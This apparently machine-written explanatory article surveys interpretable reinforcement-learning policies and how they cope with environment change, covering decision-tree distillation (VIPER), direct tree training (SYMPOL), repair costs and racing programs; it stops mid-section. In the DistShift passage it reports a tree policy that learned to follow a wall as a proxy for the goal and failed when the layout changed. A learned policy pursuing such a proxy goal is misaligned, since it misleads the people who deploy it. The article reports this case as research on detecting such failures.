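# Adapting interpretable reinforcement learning policies to changing environments

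## Readable policies and the ways an environment can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. Agents play board games and video games, recommend products, run heating and cooling plants, and control the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. Most agents store their learned behaviour in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it. Some researchers therefore replace or supplement the network with a decision tree, a set of rules, or a short program, so that a person can follow how the system decides.

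Policies are usually trained as if the environment will stay the same, but roads get wet, motors wear out and locks get new keys. These changes raise the questions of whether a readable policy will keep working and, if it doesn't, whether its readability makes it easier to repair.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) writes as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in. For a car approaching an obstacle, a state might consist of the speed and the distance. A is the set of actions, such as "brake" and "keep driving". P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. These transition probabilities make up the environment's dynamics. R(s, a) is the reward, a number that scores each step. The discount factor γ lies between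 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The return is the total discounted reward that the agent collects in an episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

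Many methods find a policy by learning a value function, Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q satisfies the recursion Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)], where E is the average over what may happen next. After each step, the learning algorithm moves the left side a little towards the right side. Once Q is accurate, the agent can take the action with the highest value. Each value depends on both the dynamics and the rewards, so a change in either can make many values wrong at once.

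A table can hold Q when there are only a handful of states. For large or continuous state spaces, neural networks represent either Q or the policy itself (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*). The network takes the state as a list of numbers, passes it through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and outputs a score for each action. Some agents also have a world model, a learned or written description that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, so that they can plan or practise without acting in the real environment.

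All of this assumes that P and R do not change over time, as Balloch (2024) states in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*.

### Policies that a person can read

An interpretable policy is one whose decisions a person can trace by reading it, without a second model to explain it. Explaining a network after the fact is less reliable. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that such explanations may not match how the network decides, and that a heatmap over the inputs shows which region is important but not why.

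Readable policies come in several forms. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, with an action at the end of each branch. A rule list is an ordered list of if–then rules, and the policy follows the first one that applies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to a degree (an obstacle may be "near" to degree 0.7), and rules in first-order logic. A logic program consists of first-order rules, which contain variables, so one rule can cover every object of a kind, as in "for any X, if X is a key and the agent has no key, go to X". Behaviour trees come from video games and robotics. Their leaves are checks and actions, and their inner nodes run the branches below them in order, either until one fails or until one succeeds.

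The policy can also be ordinary code. Kohler and colleagues print one for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With x for position and v for velocity, it computes three scores and takes the action with the largest:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

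Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, a car rolling right at v = 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes it right. If the car rolls left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the policy pushes it left. A reader can check by hand that the policy pushes the car the way it is already going, which is how the car gets out of the valley.

A rule checks the state using predicates, which are named true-or-false tests such as "oxygen is low". The vocabulary of a policy is the full set of predicates, sensors and actions that people or programs can use to build its rules. The rule "brake if the obstacle is nearer than 10 m" has a very small vocabulary, with one distance sensor and one action.

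The readable component, or symbolic part, can stand in several relations to a neural network:

- It replaces the network. Distillation fits a simpler policy to imitate a trained network; other methods train the tree or program directly.
- It steers the network. A planner or a set of rules picks the next subgoal, and a network carries it out.
- It shares the command with the network. A written controller supplies the basic command and the network adds a learned correction.
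- It filters the network's output. A shield blocks or replaces actions that its model of the environment judges too dangerous.
- It models the world for the network. Rules predict what each action will do, and a neural policy trains on those predictions.

A hybrid policy is one in which a symbolic part and a neural part jointly determine the action. A tree distilled from a network and used in its place is interpretable but not hybrid, because the network is no longer in use. The arrangement also affects which part fails when the environment changes. On a wet road, a shield's braking model may be wrong while the network behind it drives cautiously enough, or the model may be right while the network isn't cautious enough.

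### What changes, and how

An environment change is any difference from training in the dynamics, observations, rewards, goals, objects or available actions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) describes each change on three separate axes: which component changes, how the change unfolds over time, and how much of it the agent can observe. The paper focuses on networks with frozen weights that adapt through their recorded history, but the axes apply to any policy. The table applies the first axis to the braking rule.

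| What changes | Example | Effect on "brake if the obstacle is nearer than 10 m" |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The road is wet | The rule fires at the right distance, but the car needs longer to stop |
| Observations | The distance sensor reads 2 m too much | The rule fires when the obstacle is really 8 m away |
| Reward or goal | Hard braking now costs reward | The car is as safe as before and scores lower |
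| Vocabulary | The road now has traffic lights | No predicate refers to them, so no new threshold helps |
| Number of objects | Two obstacles instead of one | A tree with a single distance input has no place for the second; a logic rule about "any obstacle" still applies |

Changes also differ in how they affect the best available behaviour. Balloch classifies them using grid worlds with doors and keys. A "barrier" change makes the best solution longer, as when a door starts to need two keys. A "delta" change keeps the solution the same length but alters its content, as when the blue key opens the door instead of the yellow one. A "shortcut" makes a better solution possible, for instance by leaving the door unlocked. Shortcuts are easy to miss because the old policy keeps earning the same return, so a monitor that checks only for falling returns won't detect them.

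The basic distinction in timing is between gradual drift, such as brake pads wearing over months, and abrupt change, such as rain starting within a minute. *DARLING* (2026) divides the field this way. Balloch reserves "novelty" for a change that is sudden, impossible to anticipate and previously unseen. Run and Ding add changes that recur, for which memory is useful. If the road dries every afternoon, a system that discards its dry-road settings each morning has to find them again.

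Changing environments also differ in how much the agent is told about a change. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation toolkit for changing environments, illustrates this with an agent that crosses a frozen lake. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability θ₁, which drops to θ₂ when the ice becomes more slippery. In the easiest case the agent is told the value of θ₂, though it may lack the time to train a new policy. In a harder case it is told only that the ice has changed, and in the hardest it is told nothing. Results in one case are poor evidence of how an agent would perform in the others. As Run and Ding observe, success after a clearly announced change mostly shows that a system can use the announcement.

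### The braking rule on a wet road

The braking rule is simple enough to work through completely. A car of mass m at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². With the wheels braking as hard as the road allows, friction removes μmg of energy per metre, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². Setting ½mv² equal to μmgd gives the stopping distance:

d = v²/(2μg)

At 10 m/s and a friction of 0.7, roughly a dry road, the car stops in about 7.3 m. The rule leaves 2.7 m to spare. At a friction of 0.4 the car needs 12.7 m, and with only 10 m available it reaches the obstacle still doing about 4.6 m/s. The rule works at this speed as long as friction stays above about 0.51. That number appears nowhere in the rule. (The calculation ignores reaction time, which makes everything worse.)

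The smallest repair is a parameter edit that changes 10 to 13. The car then stops in time on both surfaces, although on a dry road it stops 5.7 m short of the obstacle. The edit works only near 10 m/s, because at 15 m/s the car needs 16.4 m to stop even on a dry road.

A structural edit changes the shape of the policy. If the vocabulary includes the predicate "wipers on", someone can split the rule in two, with 13 m when the wipers are on and 10 m otherwise. The predicate is a proxy for a slippery road, and it fails on ice or on a road that is still wet after the rain stops.

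The desired policy is "brake if the distance is less than v²/(2μg)", but the vocabulary has no measurement of speed or friction. Searching over thresholds and rules in the old vocabulary therefore can't produce this policy, and someone has to add a sensor or an estimator. If the estimator is a neural network, the rule stays readable, but it depends on a number computed by a component that people can't read.

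### Surviving a change and adapting to it

If the designer had chosen 13 m from the start, the rule would still have worked in the rain without being changed. This illustrates robustness without updating, which is how well an unchanged policy performs after the environment changes. An online update revises the policy or its model while the system is in use, based on the experience the system gathers during that use.

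Balloch notes that designers often make an agent robust by training it in more varied conditions, which is simple but can take an unmanageable amount of data and computing in complex environments. Updating doesn't require anyone to foresee the change, but the system has to gather experience of the new conditions while it performs badly. Neural networks are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what the network had learned from the old.

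Papers often use one word for both robustness and updating. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that papers commonly use "generalization" without specifying whether a policy succeeded with no adjustment, with extra context, after fine-tuning or after complete retraining. If researchers train a driving policy on twenty levels of friction and test it on a twenty-first without updating it, they have measured robustness, even if the paper's title calls it something else. Networks with memory are a borderline case. Their weights stay fixed, but recent experience changes how they act, so it seems fairer to count the interactions they need, as one would for an update.

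### Detect, locate, revise, check

Adapting to a change involves up to four steps: detecting the change, locating the part of the policy that is now wrong, revising it, and checking the revision before relying on it. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) separate these steps unusually clearly. They study machines with several actuators, such as the motors in a robot's joints, where one actuator may have weakened. Their policies are not especially readable, but the same steps apply to readable policies.

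Detecting a change usually means comparing a prediction with what happened. Hard braking slows the car by 6.9 m/s every second on the dry road and by 3.9 on the wet road, so one hard stop is enough to detect the change. But a car cruising along an empty road without braking produces much the same data on both surfaces. Nguyen and Huynh call a change "dormant" when the current policy generates exactly the same distribution of observations before and after it. More data from that policy can't reveal the change, so the agent has to act differently. The car could, for example, brake briefly when nothing is ahead.

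Some methods adapt without detecting changes. *DARLING* describes algorithms that continually discount or discard old data, and others that restart learning on a fixed schedule. It also describes algorithms that restart only when a detector raises an alarm. Balloch also holds that an agent can adapt without explicitly detecting a change. Rules that people maintain by hand do require detection, because somebody has to know there is a reason to edit them.

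Readability ought to help most with locating the fault, but a tree or rule list only shows a person which rule fired. In the rain, the braking rule fires as designed, and the false assumption is about friction. A late stop on its own could equally come from a faulty distance sensor. Nguyen and Huynh use targeted tests to locate faults. Each test excites one actuator, and their method compares the response with the response a fault would produce, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible location. They prove that errors in estimating the fault's severity cannot disturb the search for its location, because the calculation doesn't use the severity estimate.

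Revision then depends on the results of the first two steps. If G is the remaining strength of an actuator as a fraction of normal, Nguyen and Huynh multiply the command to it by E[G]/E[G²], which makes the correction smaller when G is uncertain. For example, if the evidence leaves even odds between full strength and half strength, E[G] is 0.75 and E[G²] is 0.625, so the controller multiplies the command by 1.2. If half strength were certain, it would multiply the command by 2.

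To check the revised policy, they predict its return and compute a cautious lower bound, m − σ√((1 − α)/α), where m is the mean of the prediction, σ its standard deviation and α the tolerated chance of error. At α = 0.05, the bound is about 4.4 standard deviations below the mean. If the bound exceeds a preset minimum, they use the revised policy; otherwise they use a safe fallback. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the underlying model, which assumes, among other things, that at most one actuator has failed.

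If a policy is simple, a solver can also check it across a whole region of states at once. Kohler and colleagues, for example, describe asking whether a lunar lander's policy ever thrusts downwards when the lander is close to the ground. A revised policy has to pass such tests under both the old and the new conditions, unless the old conditions will not return.

### What recovery costs

Regaining an earlier or stated level of performance requires interactions with the environment, computation and human work. Interactions are the easiest to count. Balloch defines "resilience" as the gap between the agent's best performance before the change and its performance afterwards without adaptation, which is really a measure of robustness. "Adaptive efficiency" is the number of interactions until performance settles again, and "asymptotic adaptive performance" is the level at which it settles.

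In *NovGrid* (2022), which introduced the grid-world test bed that Balloch uses, a neural agent learned to fetch a key and open a door on a 6×6 grid with two keys. The experimenters then changed which key worked. The agent, which used PPO, a common learning algorithm with no special provision for change, took about 300,000 more steps to settle, at a reward of 0.8, lower than before. A readable policy might only need "yellow" replaced with "blue". This comparison slightly overstates the readable policy's advantage, because it leaves out the work of finding which word to replace.

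Counting steps until performance settles makes an agent that quickly settles at a poor level look efficient. Run and Ding's recovery time avoids this by setting a target. It is the smallest number of steps k after the change such that the agent's average return, over a window of w steps starting there, reaches a fraction α of what the best policy for the new environment would achieve. An agent that never reaches the target has no finite recovery time. Setting the target requires knowing the best policy's return, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely elsewhere. Neither measure includes the hours an engineer spends rewriting a rule or adding a sensor.

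### Measuring readability

An update can also make a policy harder to read. The wet-road repair turned one rule into two, and a few dozen similar repairs would leave too many rules to read comfortably. To track this, we need a measure of readability.

Researchers commonly measure a policy's readability by counting the nodes of a tree, the conditions in each rule, or the average number of conditions the policy checks per decision. This average can be very different from the total number of tests. A balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests but uses only six for any one decision. A list of 63 one-condition rules also contains 63 tests, but the average number it checks depends on how often the early rules apply, and in the worst case it checks all 63. A count can also mislead by including tests that don't affect the action. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision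 Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows a tree for balancing a pole on a cart in which two of the tests each lead to the same action whether the result is true or false.

Kohler and colleagues connect the counts to the older idea of simulatability, or how well a person can work out a model's output by hand. They estimate the effort of computing one action by how long a computer takes to choose it, and the effort of reading the whole policy by its size in bytes. They first rewrite every policy as step-by-step Python, because optimised library code would otherwise make large and small policies look alike. Trees are more readable than neural networks by time per decision, but a compact network can be more readable by size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The kind of policy that gives the best return for its size varied from task to task.

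These properties all describe the text of a policy and don't measure whether people understand it. Qian and colleagues' system, for example, uses a neural network to compress the screen of an Atari game into 16 numbers, then fits a decision tree to those numbers. The tree may be small, but a test such as "feature 7 is above 0.3" means little to a reader who doesn't know what feature 7 is. Kohler and colleagues had already made the general point in their 2024 workshop paper that readable policies need meaningful states, such as objects in the image rather than pixels.

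Testing whether people understand a policy requires human participants. In the 2019 work on trees, participants rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7, which measures how well they think they understand. Qian and colleagues' protocol is stricter because participants see a game state and the readable policy and have to work out which action the agent will take. This still only tests whether people can follow a policy that works. Repairing a policy is a different skill, which researchers could test by giving participants the braking rule and a log of late stops and checking whether they make the right change.

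## Decision trees copied from a neural network, or trained in its place

Neural networks suit trial-and-error learning because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, so the learning algorithm can calculate which way to adjust the weight. This doesn't work for decision trees, because moving a threshold from 10 m to 10.1 m usually changes no decisions and occasionally reverses one. Researchers therefore either distil a trained network into a tree or adapt the learning algorithm to train the tree directly. The choice matters when the environment changes, because a copied tree can't acquire new behaviour until its network has learned it.

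### How VIPER copies a network

The simplest way to copy a network, called behaviour cloning, is to record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fit a tree to the recording. The tree learns only about states the network reaches, so one mistake can put it in a state the recording doesn't cover, where it is likely to make another. The DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm avoids this by running the tree and having the network label the states the tree reaches.

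Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended DAgger into an algorithm named VIPER. They wanted policies that a solver could check, which is much easier for trees than for networks. VIPER works as follows:

1. Train a neural network, the teacher, with ordinary reinforcement learning, and keep its value function Q.
2. Run the current policy for M episodes. In the first round this is the teacher, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
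3. Label every visited state with the action the teacher would take there, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing each state with probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return the teacher expects from state s.
5. Fit a tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down and picks the test that best separates the actions at each node.
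6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 N times and keep the tree that performs best.

The weighting in step 4 is VIPER's addition to DAgger. Suppose there are two actions, and that their Q-values are 10 and 9.5 in one state and 10 and 0 in another. The teacher takes the better action in both, so V is 10 in both. The first state gets a weight of 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 and the second gets 10 − 0 = 10. If both states are equally common in the data, VIPER draws the second twenty times as often. This matches what is at stake, since a tree would have to choose wrongly twenty times in states like the first to lose as much as it loses from one wrong choice in the second. A small tree has to make some mistakes, and the weights push them to where they are cheap. (With more than two actions, the weight assumes the worst possible mistake, so it can overstate the loss.)

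Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which choosing the policy that agrees most often with the teacher gives the wrong policy. In a corridor, the teacher walks left and turns down at one particular cell to collect a reward of T, the length of the episode. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at that cell, so it misses the turn and gets no reward. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but it reaches a reward at the other end that is less than 1 point smaller than the teacher's.

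They also prove a bound on how much less reward a copy can earn than its teacher. Leaving out minor terms, the shortfall is at most uTε for DAgger, where ε is the average training loss and u is the most reward a single mistake can lose, and at most Tε with the weighted loss. The second bound is less of an improvement than it looks, because the weighted ε already includes the reward lost to mistakes. The proof also requires a convex loss, which trees don't have, so for trees VIPER is a heuristic.

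VIPER learned to play the video game Pong from seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. After 80 rounds of ten games, it had a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, for a score of 21. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. On cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, three nodes were enough. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the teacher's 4,189. A solver may be able to handle a tree of that size, but it is too large for a person to read in practice.

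Later results on the weights are mixed. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) confirms that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's, but shows that trees with a better trade-off between size and performance exist. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the weights gave no advantage on the original Pong when both methods could use the same number of nodes. They suggest inaccurate Q-values and their own way of limiting tree size as possible reasons. In Kohler and colleagues' 2025 study, the weighted version did best on Atari games. The evidence for running the student during training is stronger, since DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning on the control and robot tasks in that study.

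### What the copy loses

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) use "information loss" to mean the difference between the policy optimised in training and the tree people end up reading. To measure it, they trained networks on five control tasks and fitted trees to 25 recorded episodes from each network. On Pendulum, where the agent swings a pendulum upright and returns closer to zero are better, the network scored −169 in validation, while the copied tree scored −1,251 at depth five and −854 at depth eight. On LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the network scored 256, while the copied tree scored −197 at depth five and −150 at depth eight.

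Some of this loss could come from recording only twenty-five episodes. But Marton and colleagues also ran VIPER, which gathers data from the tree's mistakes, and its depth-eight trees still scored only −169 on LunarLander.

A likelier cause is the shape of the decision boundary. In Pong, a sensible policy compares the height of the ball with the height of the paddle. If we plot one height against the other, the boundary between "move up" and "move down" is a diagonal line. Each test in an axis-aligned tree compares one number with a threshold, so the tree can only make horizontal and vertical cuts. It has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and each extra step requires more nodes.

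Kohler and Delfosse's 2024 system, INTERPRETER, deals with this by also allowing tests on the difference between two inputs, such as "ball height minus paddle height is below 3". Trees with such tests are called oblique. INTERPRETER's 64-node oblique trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, while axis-aligned trees scored far lower. The oblique trees failed on two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

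The 2019 work on differentiable trees instead trained a "soft" tree and hardened it afterwards. A soft tree sends a fraction of each decision down both branches, so small changes have small effects and ordinary training works, but the tree is hard to read. Marton and colleagues print one for CartPole, a version of cart-pole, whose first test is σ(−1.14s₀ − 0.30s₁ + 0.94s₂ + 0.11s₃ + 0.99), where the s values are the four inputs and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. When they hardened soft trees by keeping one input per test, the average return on CartPole fell from 500 to 128.

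Marton and colleagues argue that information loss also undermines the explanation, because people can't be sure they are reading the policy that training produced. This is a serious problem if the network stays in control and the tree only explains it. If the tree replaces the network, people read the policy that actually runs, and the information loss lowers its return instead.

### Training the tree directly

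Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, keeps the tree hard and axis-aligned throughout training. It starts with a full tree of depth seven, which has 127 tests and 128 leaves. Each test stores a score and a threshold for every input, but uses only the input with the highest score. If that input has the value s and the threshold is τ, the result of the test is

round(σ(s − τ))

which is 1 if s is above τ and 0 if it is below. With s = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, for example, σ(−0.2) is 0.45, which rounds to 0, a plain "no". When the algorithm works out how to improve the tree, it pretends the rounding isn't there. The curve σ has a slope of about 0.25 at that point, so the algorithm can tell which way to move the threshold. The same trick lets it change which input a test uses.

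The learning signal comes from PPO, the algorithm behind the NovGrid agent. PPO computes the ratio r between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. It then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a good action earns no more credit once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, which discourages large jumps. A separate neural network estimates the expected returns during training, but the finished policy consists of the tree alone.

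A tree policy can still change abruptly, because changing the test at the top sends many states down a different branch, where different tests apply. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and increases the batch size at the same rate. Without the growing batches, its average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.37 instead of 0.99.

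The table shows some of the results, each averaged over 25 test episodes, five from each of five training runs. "Copied" means a tree fitted to recordings of the network. VIPER can't handle Pendulum because its actions are continuous.

| Task | SYMPOL | Copied, depth 5 | Copied, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −75 | −72 |
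| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | – | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 | −169 | 241 |
| Empty room, random start | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.963 |
| Room with a lava barrier | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.760 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes on the control tasks after pruning, compared with 60 for the copied trees of depth five and 292 for those of depth eight. They did much better than the copies on Pendulum and in the two rooms. In the lava room SYMPOL even beat the network, but the network's score of 0.760 is about what four good training runs and one complete failure would average, so its lower score probably reflects unreliable training more than a limit on what networks can do.

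The clear failure is LunarLander, where the tree scores −57, better than every other tree but far below the 200 points that count as solving the task. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, argues that axis-aligned tests work best when each input has its own direct relationship to the answer, as when checking for lava ahead. Landing a spacecraft fits that description poorly because the right thrust depends on height, speed and tilt together.

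### A tree that had learned the wrong goal

Marton and colleagues also used SYMPOL to find a policy that succeeded for the wrong reasons. In DistShift, a small grid world, the agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL's tree solved this task reliably, with a return of 0.939.

When the researchers read the tree, they saw that it kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and avoided lava. It had not learned to look for the goal, but in this layout following the wall happens to lead there. The researchers predicted that the policy would fail elsewhere and tested it with the goal and the lava in new positions. The agent got stuck at the lava. In one run it passed right beside the goal and kept going. Neural policies failed in the same way, but nobody could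 have seen that from their weights.

The researchers then retrained SYMPOL with domain randomization, which means varying the environment during training, in this case the positions of the goal and the lava. The new tree solved the randomised levels they show. It has seven tests, and in words it runs:

- If the goal is directly to the left or right, turn towards it.
- Otherwise, if there is a wall two squares ahead, check whether the goal is diagonally ahead to the right. If it is, turn left if there is lava on the right, and otherwise move forward. If it isn't, move forward if the goal is straight ahead, and otherwise turn left.
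- Otherwise, turn right if there is lava straight ahead, and move forward if there isn't.

The new tree is just as easy to inspect. One branch moves the agent forward when there is a wall two squares ahead and the goal is diagonally to the right, but it doesn't check the next square for lava. This is harmless only if the levels never have lava there, which a person could now verify.

Reading the tree helped the researchers detect and locate the problem before any return had fallen. They fixed it by ordinary retraining in more varied conditions, so the new tree is more robust but doesn't update itself in use. This was also an easy case. DistShift is designed to test for this kind of failure, so the researchers knew what to look for, and the tree's tests refer to goals and walls, which anyone can understand.

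### Whether readability costs performance

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that a maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions always has an optimal policy that is a decision tree of depth O(log k + 2ᵈ). They assume the algorithm is given the map. In a two-dimensional maze, doubling the number of obstacles therefore adds only a few tests to each decision.

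The proof for flat maps extends the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds two lines through the goal. Some shortest path always runs between the points where these lines cross, so a standard route-finding algorithm can compute the distance from each crossing to the goal. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, then compares the corners of that rectangle and sends the agent to the one on the shortest total route.

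With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction, so the tree needs about eight tests to find the column, eight to find the row and three to compare the corners. Nineteen tests per decision is manageable, but the whole tree has to cover about 40,000 rectangles, and the corner tests compare sums of distances. Kohler and colleagues (2025) object that the proof shows that such a tree exists, but not that anyone could read it. Their objection seems right, because the theorem shows only that optimal behaviour in a known maze takes few steps to look up, and people mean more than that by "readable".

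The 2025 study compares about 40,000 policies distilled from existing expert networks. They include linear formulas, axis-aligned and oblique trees with up to 128 nodes, and networks with at most two layers of 16 units. A small network best balanced return and readability on LunarLander, and a tree did so on Pong. Policies had to be fairly simple to solve Pong, possibly because simplicity stops a policy from overfitting its training data. No distilled policy solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 numbers in its state. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable the good policies were.

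The Seaquest result doesn't prove that a readable policy is impossible there. Only about 400 of the policies were for Atari games, and all of them were copies, so they may have failed because of the copying. SYMPOL helps to test this explanation on LunarLander, where the better copied tree scored −150, the directly trained tree scored −57, and the network scored 241. Training a small axis-aligned tree directly therefore closed about a quarter of the gap, so copying explains some of it, but most of it remains.

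The amount of performance lost by making a policy readable depends on the task and the type of tree. The loss is close to zero in grid worlds where the tests match the task, but on LunarLander it is large enough that small axis-aligned trees crash instead of landing. Apart from the DistShift test, though, all these scores come from the environments the policies were trained for, so they don't measure how much work it takes to maintain a tree once the environment changes.

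### Refitting a tree after a change

Updating a distilled tree requires updating its teacher first, which can be slow, as it was for the NovGrid agent when its key changed. Refitting the tree before the teacher has finished learning doesn't help much. INTERPRETER's trees, for example, did poorly when they copied networks whose training hadn't converged. VIPER also assumes that the teacher and its Q-values don't change.

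The refit is fairly quick. INTERPRETER fits ten trees, collects 10,000 steps of experience for each, and finishes within minutes, most of them spent running the environment. DAgger keeps every labelled state, so the old data still carry the old teacher's labels. The new teacher can relabel the states with very little computation, but some of them may no longer occur, and the data won't contain new states until a policy runs in the changed environment.

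The larger problem may be reading and checking the result. CART chooses the top test first and fits everything below it to the states that each branch receives, so a small change in the labels can rearrange the whole tree. Suppose that "speed above 8" sorts 90 of 100 states correctly and "distance below 10" sorts 89, and that CART puts the more accurate test at the top. (It actually uses a related measure of how cleanly a test separates the actions.) After the road gets wet, the teacher changes its action in six states. If the speed test had been right about five of those and the distance test about two, the scores become 86 and 91. The distance test moves to the top, and CART refits both branches. Someone who approved the old tree then has to check the whole new tree, even though the teacher's behaviour is the same in 94% of the states.

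VIPER's weights can cause the same problem even where the teacher's actions don't change. If a wet road lowers the value of the second-best action in our earlier example from 9.5 to 4, that state's weight rises from 0.5 to 6. The state then has twelve times as much influence on the tree, although the correct action there is still the same.

Marton and colleagues point out that changing a test near the top of a tree can completely change the path a state takes through it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) reports the same instability in soft trees whose nodes are all trained at once. Neither the VIPER nor the SYMPOL experiments measure how much of an old tree survives a refit, although this would be easy to measure and useful to know.

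One way to protect the audited part is to add to it without changing it. Bastani and colleagues did this with a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. They traced this to a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top that gives those states a safer action. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the new policy never loses. All other states still go through the old tree, so a reader only has to study the addition.

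That repair fixed a mistake in an unchanged environment, and the proof relied on an exact model of the game. If the environment changed, someone would also have to correct the model, or the solver's proofs would apply only to the old game. Repairs of this kind also accumulate at the top of the tree, where every decision has to pass through them. Some methods avoid this by extending the tree at its leaves, one split at a time.

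SYMPOL trains a tree without a teacher network, so there is no wait for one to be trained. Training for a million steps takes about 30 seconds on a graphics processor when the simulator can run many copies of the environment at once, and about 400 seconds for LunarLander, where it can't. If engineers can put the change into a simulator, retraining therefore takes very little computation. Without a simulator, a heating controller that acts every 15 minutes would take over 28 years to collect a million steps. Continuing to train the old tree might take fewer steps, but Marton and colleagues don't test this, and nothing in the method keeps the tests near the top of the tree from changing.

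### Trees that control heating

The heat-pump study compared fixed policies and did not refit its trees, although weather and buildings keep changing. It trained a teacher and its trees on two months of data and evaluated them on a separate 14 days. The trees had 3 to 31 tests. Given enough tests, trees grown step by step, with more tests where they were useful, came closer to the teacher's return than full trees of the same size.

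*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) describes a more complete procedure for controlling a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The procedure uses a learned model of the building to work out good decisions for many situations, fits a tree to them with CART, and then runs an algorithm that finds and corrects faulty nodes. These corrections fix errors in the extracted tree but do not adapt it to changes in the building. If new windows changed how quickly the rooms lose heat, an engineer would have to update the building model and then repeat the other steps.

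These results don't show how much effort it takes to refit a tree as conditions drift, but the heat-pump study suggests that collecting data could be a greater burden than computation. If a refit needed another two months of measurements, the new tree would be ready in a different season from the one in which its data was collected.

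## Racing programs on tracks they were not trained on

The effort of refitting a policy matters less if refitting is rarely needed. Several papers report that programs keep working in unfamiliar conditions where neural networks fail. The best-known evidence comes from a racing simulator, where short programs finished laps on new tracks while the networks used to train them crashed. Later experiments trace much of this difference to how researchers trained the networks.

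### Two formulas that drive a car

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) uses The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS) in practice mode, which leaves out pit stops and other race strategy. The policy reads 29 sensors and sets the accelerator and steering. A new track doesn't change the car or its sensors, but its bends can put the car in situations that never came up in training.

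The researchers restricted their programs to a small language of PID controllers and if–then–else statements that switch between them. A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller is a standard engineering formula for keeping a measured quantity near a target. In this language it is

c₁ × (target − latest reading) + c₂ × (sum of the last five gaps from the target) + c₃ × (previous reading − latest reading)

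The first term pushes towards the target, the second pushes harder if the gap persists, and the third resists sudden changes. The search must find the constants, sensors and switching conditions.

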